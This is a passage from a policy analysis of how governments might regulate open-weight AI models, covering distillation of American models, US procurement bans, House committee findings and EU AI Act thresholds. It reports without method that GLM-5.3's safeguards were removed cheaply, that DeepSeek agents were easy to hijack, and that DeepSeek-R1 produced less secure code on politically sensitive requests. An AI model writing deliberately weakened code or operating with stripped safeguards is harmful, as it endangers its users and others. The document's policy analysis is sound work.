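This evidence deserves some caution because models often come out late, and the people involved may find it easier to blame American restrictions than to admit technical trouble. GLM-5.5 is also ambitious, with roughly 3 trillion weights. During the delay, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says it matches models three or four times as large. If that is true, better design has already made up for some of the delay.

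Still, the account of GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to direct evidence that a Chinese flagship model depended on distillation. It also suggests that the effect so far came from the closed laboratories' own defences, since the government had not yet penalised anyone for copying.

### Less danger or a longer lead

Most of these measures protect American companies' property or the country's technological lead. They could also reduce danger, mainly by delaying more capable open-weight models.

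| Measure | What it mainly protects | How much it could reduce danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits under existing law | The closed developer's property | Very little, because a judgment usually comes long after the model's release |
| Information sharing and voluntary standards | The closed developer's property | Some, if copiers can no longer switch from one laboratory to another |
| H.R. 8283 and sanctions | Property and national advantage | Uncertain, because they have to deter laboratories that may expect punishment anyway |
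| Limits on remote access to chips | National advantage, including military advantage | Probably the most, because they slow original research as well as copying |

None of these proposals distinguishes between a laboratory that publishes its weights and one that keeps them on its own servers. H.R. 8283, as introduced, would treat both as attackers if they copied a closed model, though only publishing the weights would make the copied abilities permanently available to anyone. Sanctions might make publishing relatively more attractive, because a company that can't take payments from American customers can still give its model away.

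Stopping the copying today would also not affect the models that are already public. Anyone can keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, even if the US government sanctions its developer, Moonshot. Other developers can also download a strong open-weight model, run it privately and train their own models on its full output probabilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no way to block this. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that abilities taken from American models are already spreading among Chinese laboratories through published techniques and open-weight releases.

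## Proposals on the release and use of open-weight models

Governments can also regulate open-weight models directly, regardless of where their capabilities came from. They can set conditions for publishing weights or limit who may use weights that are already public. Most American proposals so far limit use. Such limits can protect a government agency from a badly secured model, but they do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

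### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with risk thresholds, and be ready to restrict access to weights if a model crossed one. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had led to the study, but he did not reverse the study's main conclusion. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models.

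The government has since become much more worried about Chinese models. By July 2026, officials were considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage their use without a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios reporting. In November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and officials had not yet restricted the models themselves. The same article notes that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

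Anthropic's closed models have faced a much harsher measure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). This probably explains why some accounts date Fable's release to early June and others to 1 July. The department could not have forced a similar shutdown of GLM-5.3, because a Chinese company published it from China and it has no central service to switch off.

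### The House committees' inquiry

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published the fullest official case for doing more in a report on 20 November 2026. They had opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July after one of its founders wrote on X about using Kimi. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the questions they pursued, including where the models came from, how companies acquire them, and whether their developers had distilled other models without permission. The committees also asked whether American businesses had any choice besides expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

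All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, investigators also read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The chairmen present the companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions no allegation that any of them broke the law.

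| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models; the three companies described their own use |
| Cost, customisation and strong performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models |
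| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, and American firms also supply training data | The September advisory on distillation; a Forbes report that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories |
| China uses open release deliberately to make other countries dependent | State Council policy, state investment, subsidised computing and stricter new licences |
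| The risks are growing | GLM-5.3's hacking ability, the cheap removal of its safeguards, insecure code from some Chinese models, and interest from the Chinese military |

The best-supported finding is that American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb told investigators that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending may therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, since one download can serve millions of customers and a testing system may download the same model every night.

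The finding on copying is weaker. The chairmen rely on the September advisory, which infers the importance of distillation from the size of the campaigns. The chairmen's own figure for sales of training data points to another source of progress. If Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year on expert-labelled data from American firms, that is far more than the roughly $2 million that MiniMax's alleged collection of Claude's answers might have cost. The two sums don't show which data helped more, but with that much purchased data, stolen answers are less necessary to explain the laboratories' results.

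**On dependence**, the chairmen compare Chinese models with telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen also say that the models' developers are running heavy losses with state support and starting to charge large users.

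The comparison works better for tracing models than for replacing them. As the chairmen say, a renamed model inside another company's product is harder to find than a radio on a mast. But replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment. DoorDash estimated that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A company that keeps a copy of a model can also go on using it if Alibaba changes the terms for later versions, so the dependence is mostly on future releases.

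China may gain more from the use of its open models at home than abroad. USCC's *Two Loops*, from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, which produces specialised data for improving the models. Use abroad may not produce the same benefit, since a copy of Qwen running on Airbnb's American servers need not send Alibaba any data.

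The finding on risk combines dangers to a model's users with dangers to everyone else. Some Chinese models reportedly write less secure code when a request involves politically sensitive subjects. For example, the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time in ordinary tests and 27% when told that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. An American company can avoid that danger by choosing another model, but this won't protect it from an attacker who uses GLM-5.3. According to the chairmen, removing that model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

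The military evidence consists mainly of procurement records. In July, a tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These records show that the Chinese military wants the models, but restricting Airbnb's use of them would not end the military's access.

### What the committees recommend

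The chairmen make 12 recommendations under five headings: "Build the American Alternative", "Know What Is Running", "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". Some, such as penalties for extraction, concern copying, while the others mostly concern which models Americans use and what they know about them.

The proposed alternative is a national programme to develop open-weight models. Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin argues on safety grounds that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. Better American models might persuade companies like Airbnb to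 switch, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was best at hacking.

To find out which models are already in use, the committees want a standard for recording a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already produce bills of materials, which list a product's components, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. For an AI product, the list would name the model inside it and that model's ancestors, so a Composer 2 customer would have seen the name Kimi K2.5 on launch day.

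Unless someone checked it, the list would be only as reliable as the company that wrote it. An auditor with access to Composer 2's weights could confirm that it descends from K2.5, but any use of GPT-4o in developing K2.5 would appear on the list only if Moonshot chose to declare it.

The committees also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, ban them from federal systems and contract work with a narrow waiver, and ban them from high-risk parts of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted by Smalley in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), thinks companies and utilities will otherwise ignore security to save money upfront.

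### Procurement bans

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in the first weeks of 2025. The bans were mainly a response to DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to servers in China. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server avoids that problem, but attackers may still be able to hijack the model easily.

According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) would ban federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any they already have, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the bill on 1 October 2026. It also covers software built on such models, so it could stop an agency from buying Composer 2 even though an American company sells it.

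Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence authorisation for 2027 would apply to the Defense Department and names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

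The ban's scope would depend on the meaning of "substantially". NVIDIA has documented that it trained some of its 2025 Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. Read broadly, the ban could therefore exclude one of the main American alternatives to Chinese models, but read narrowly, it would let a company distil a Chinese model and sell the result to the Pentagon. Officials would need either a reliable test for distillation, which does not exist for text without a watermark, or a sworn declaration from the seller.

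A procurement ban makes most sense as protection for the buyer. CAISI found that DeepSeek agents were much easier to hijack than American ones, which is a good reason to keep them away from government email. The ban would do little to prevent misuse, because it applies only to sellers and agencies. It could still have wider commercial effects. Zhou expects defence contractors and other regulated companies to become more cautious about Chinese models.

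### Licensing and testing before release

Preventing misuse would require acting before publication. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. As a concession to open weights, the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Any duty imposed after release is limited in the same way, because developers can't shut down copies that others hold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a smaller, cheaper model could be just as dangerous. Distillation strengthens that objection, since it lets developers improve a model without spending much more on training.

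The federal government has a voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026, for reviewing models before release, but the public can't examine it. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld all 30 records it found in response to a lawsuit, including the seven-page framework.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust claims when they cooperate against distillation and other security threats. To qualify, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Customers could then plan around American releases, and competition between the companies hosting the models would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

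This proposal could reduce dependence on Chinese models and give outsiders a say in what gets published. Its effect on risk depends on whether evaluators test a deliberately altered version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or only the published version. Evaluators could also require developers to filter biological training data as a condition of release. However, the schedule gives laboratories a reason to want lenient tests, because it puts them under pressure to publish by a certain date.

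A licence could either set a fixed limit on dangerous ability or compare a model with those already available. The comparison is easier to defend to a company that asks why it can't publish what Z.ai has published, but it has the same weakness as assessing marginal risk, because the baseline rises with every release.

### How the EU treats open weights

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A provider must normally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

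Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence freely allows people to use, change and share them, and if the weights and basic information about the design and use are public. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence that makes some commercial users negotiate separately does not qualify. Kimi K3's licence requires this of larger companies that sell access to models, so K3 is probably not exempt even though anyone can download it.

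Every provider must summarise its training content. On the Commission's template, providers must state whether they trained on data generated by other AI models, including through distillation, and name those models. A Chinese laboratory that made its model available in Europe would therefore have to name Claude if it had trained on Claude's outputs. A laboratory that uses resellers to hide its access is unlikely to disclose this, but the Commission could punish a false answer without knowing how much the copying helped.

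An open model loses the exemptions if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. The provider must then evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights makes several of these duties hard to perform, because the provider can't see most incidents or repair most copies.

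The computing threshold misses some important models. Using the common estimate of six operations per token for each weight in use, DeepSeek's published figures for V3 (37 billion weights in use, 14.8 trillion tokens) give

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That figure, for the model on which DeepSeek built R1, is a third of the threshold. Training a student model that uses 50 billion weights at a time on 26 billion tokens of Claude's answers takes only about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the answers would probably add a similarly small amount. Distillation can therefore improve a model considerably while adding very little to the computing total that regulators look at.

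Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the line at a third of the computing used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model used, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. A modifier who exceeds the limit takes on duties only for the changes. Cursor would be well over the limit if it offers Composer 2 in Europe, since its executive said that the Kimi base accounted for only a quarter of the total computing, which means the further training used about three times as much as the original.

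Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold for becoming a provider. At $2 per processor-hour, $4,400 buys 2,200 hours, or about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations on the assumptions used earlier. For an original model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, that is roughly a thousandth of the threshold. The rule sensibly exempts small companies that adapt a model for their own customers. But a person who strips out the refusals and uploads the result also takes on none of a provider's duties, though criminal law still applies to what people do with it.

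The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. A recall could remove an open-weight model from the main download sites in Europe, but it could not remove the copies already made.

### Britain and China

Britain has relied on existing regulators and government testing rather than a general AI law. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are useful to defenders even without legal force. But when the institute tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out, it had no power to stop the release, whatever it found. Its results for K3.1 Pro appeared more than a month after that model's weights.

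China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer services to the Chinese public to control the services' content and, in many cases, undergo a security assessment. The rules regulate services more than model files, and do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The government has also promoted open release. The House chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argues that open weights stop a few technology giants from keeping control of AI.

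China may be becoming less willing to share its models. Draft Chinese export controls came out in October 2026, and the House chairmen cite reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, a rule that kept the best weights in China could slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than anything Washington has proposed. Such a rule might equally be meant to protect a commercial lead. If Chinese companies instead sold access from their own servers, they could monitor users and apply classifiers, but their customers would lose the control and privacy that made the models attractive.

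Chinese regulators also have safety concerns. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports a state-led project to test models for problems such as data leaks and false statements. Such a benchmark would improve safety for ordinary users, but it would reveal little about misuse without separate tests of altered weights.

### The case for leaving weights open

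Some of the strongest supporters of open weights would gain from them, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, praised DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in Beijing in July 2025 and called China's open-source AI a catalyst for global progress. Zhou points out that NVIDIA benefits when more companies run their own models, because they need chips to do it. NVIDIA has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models.

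**Competition** is the main concern of the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who warned in a 2023 talk that leading AI companies could use regulation to shut out open-source rivals. The following year, Y Combinator organised a letter against SB 1047 with more than 100 start-ups. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups in Washington, argues that open models let small companies build products without paying to train their own. A licensing system would probably burden small developers most, since testing costs about the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers would answer much of this objection, provided that none of them could publish a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

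In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts argue that pressure on DoorDash would raise prices for American businesses and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but the House chairmen largely agree with it on this point, having found that American developers offer nothing comparable at the same price. A ban before such an alternative existed would be expensive, and disclosure would cost much less.

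Privacy is a reason to keep weights available even if a closed model performs better. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. The committees accept that hosting a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. US hosting does not address insecure code or hijacking, so the user still has to test the model.

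**Research access** may be the hardest benefit to replace. Research on how shallow safety training is, for example, needed the weights of models with and without that training. Closed companies could share their weights with researchers, but they would choose which ones and could later withdraw access. Releasing the weights of older or smaller models would preserve much of this research without publishing the most dangerous models, although some effects appear only in large models.

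**The weakness of national rules** is the most serious practical objection to a ban on open weights. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether such a ban could work at all. Encryption software is a discouraging precedent. The United States restricted it as a military export in the 1990s, but supporters of one program, PGP, published its source code as a printed book that people abroad could scan, and the government relaxed most of its controls in 2000.

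The largest AI models are easier to police than PGP was. Few people have the two dozen high-end processors needed to run a model like Kimi K3 at home, so a government could regulate the cloud companies that host it. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints. Rules on cloud companies would not cover smaller models, private data centres or hosts in other countries. Compression and better hardware will also make today's large models easier to run.

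Rules on future releases face a different problem, because a single laboratory outside them can publish for everyone. Suppose that five laboratories are each able to build a model with some dangerous ability, and that each has an independent 30% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If one country stops its only laboratory from publishing, the chance falls to 76%. If rules stop four of the five laboratories, it falls to 30%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement between countries could achieve much more than a national rule, which can look almost useless on its own. For the same reason, a rule in China, where several of the leading open-weight laboratories are based, would matter more than the same rule in the United States.

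This objection is therefore strongest against a unilateral American ban. It is weaker against testing, which gives defenders a warning regardless of what other countries do, and against delaying a release by some weeks while software companies fix the flaws the model can find.

### Which part of the argument each measure addresses

| Measure | Premise it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and H.R. 8283 | Copying | Laboratories can publish dangerous models of their own |
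| Disclosure by users and an AI bill of materials | None directly, though they help trace renamed models | They rely on declarations, and criminals won't make any |
| Procurement bans | Missing safeguards, for the agencies and contractors covered | Everyone else can still use the models |
| Support for American open-weight models | Missing safeguards, if the new models are better guarded | Their refusals would be just as easy to remove |
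| EU summary of training content | Copying | A dishonest developer can leave out the teacher |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Missing safeguards and dangerous capability | Models trained with less computing can escape, and copies survive a recall |
| Testing the model as released | Missing safeguards | The result may not hold once somebody changes the weights |
| Testing a deliberately altered version before release | Removal and dangerous capability | It prevents harm only if a bad result can delay or stop publication |
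| Filtering training data as a condition of release | Removal and dangerous capability | It suits biology better than hacking |
| Chinese limits on overseas access to weights | Dangerous capability | Existing copies stay in use, and developers elsewhere can still publish |
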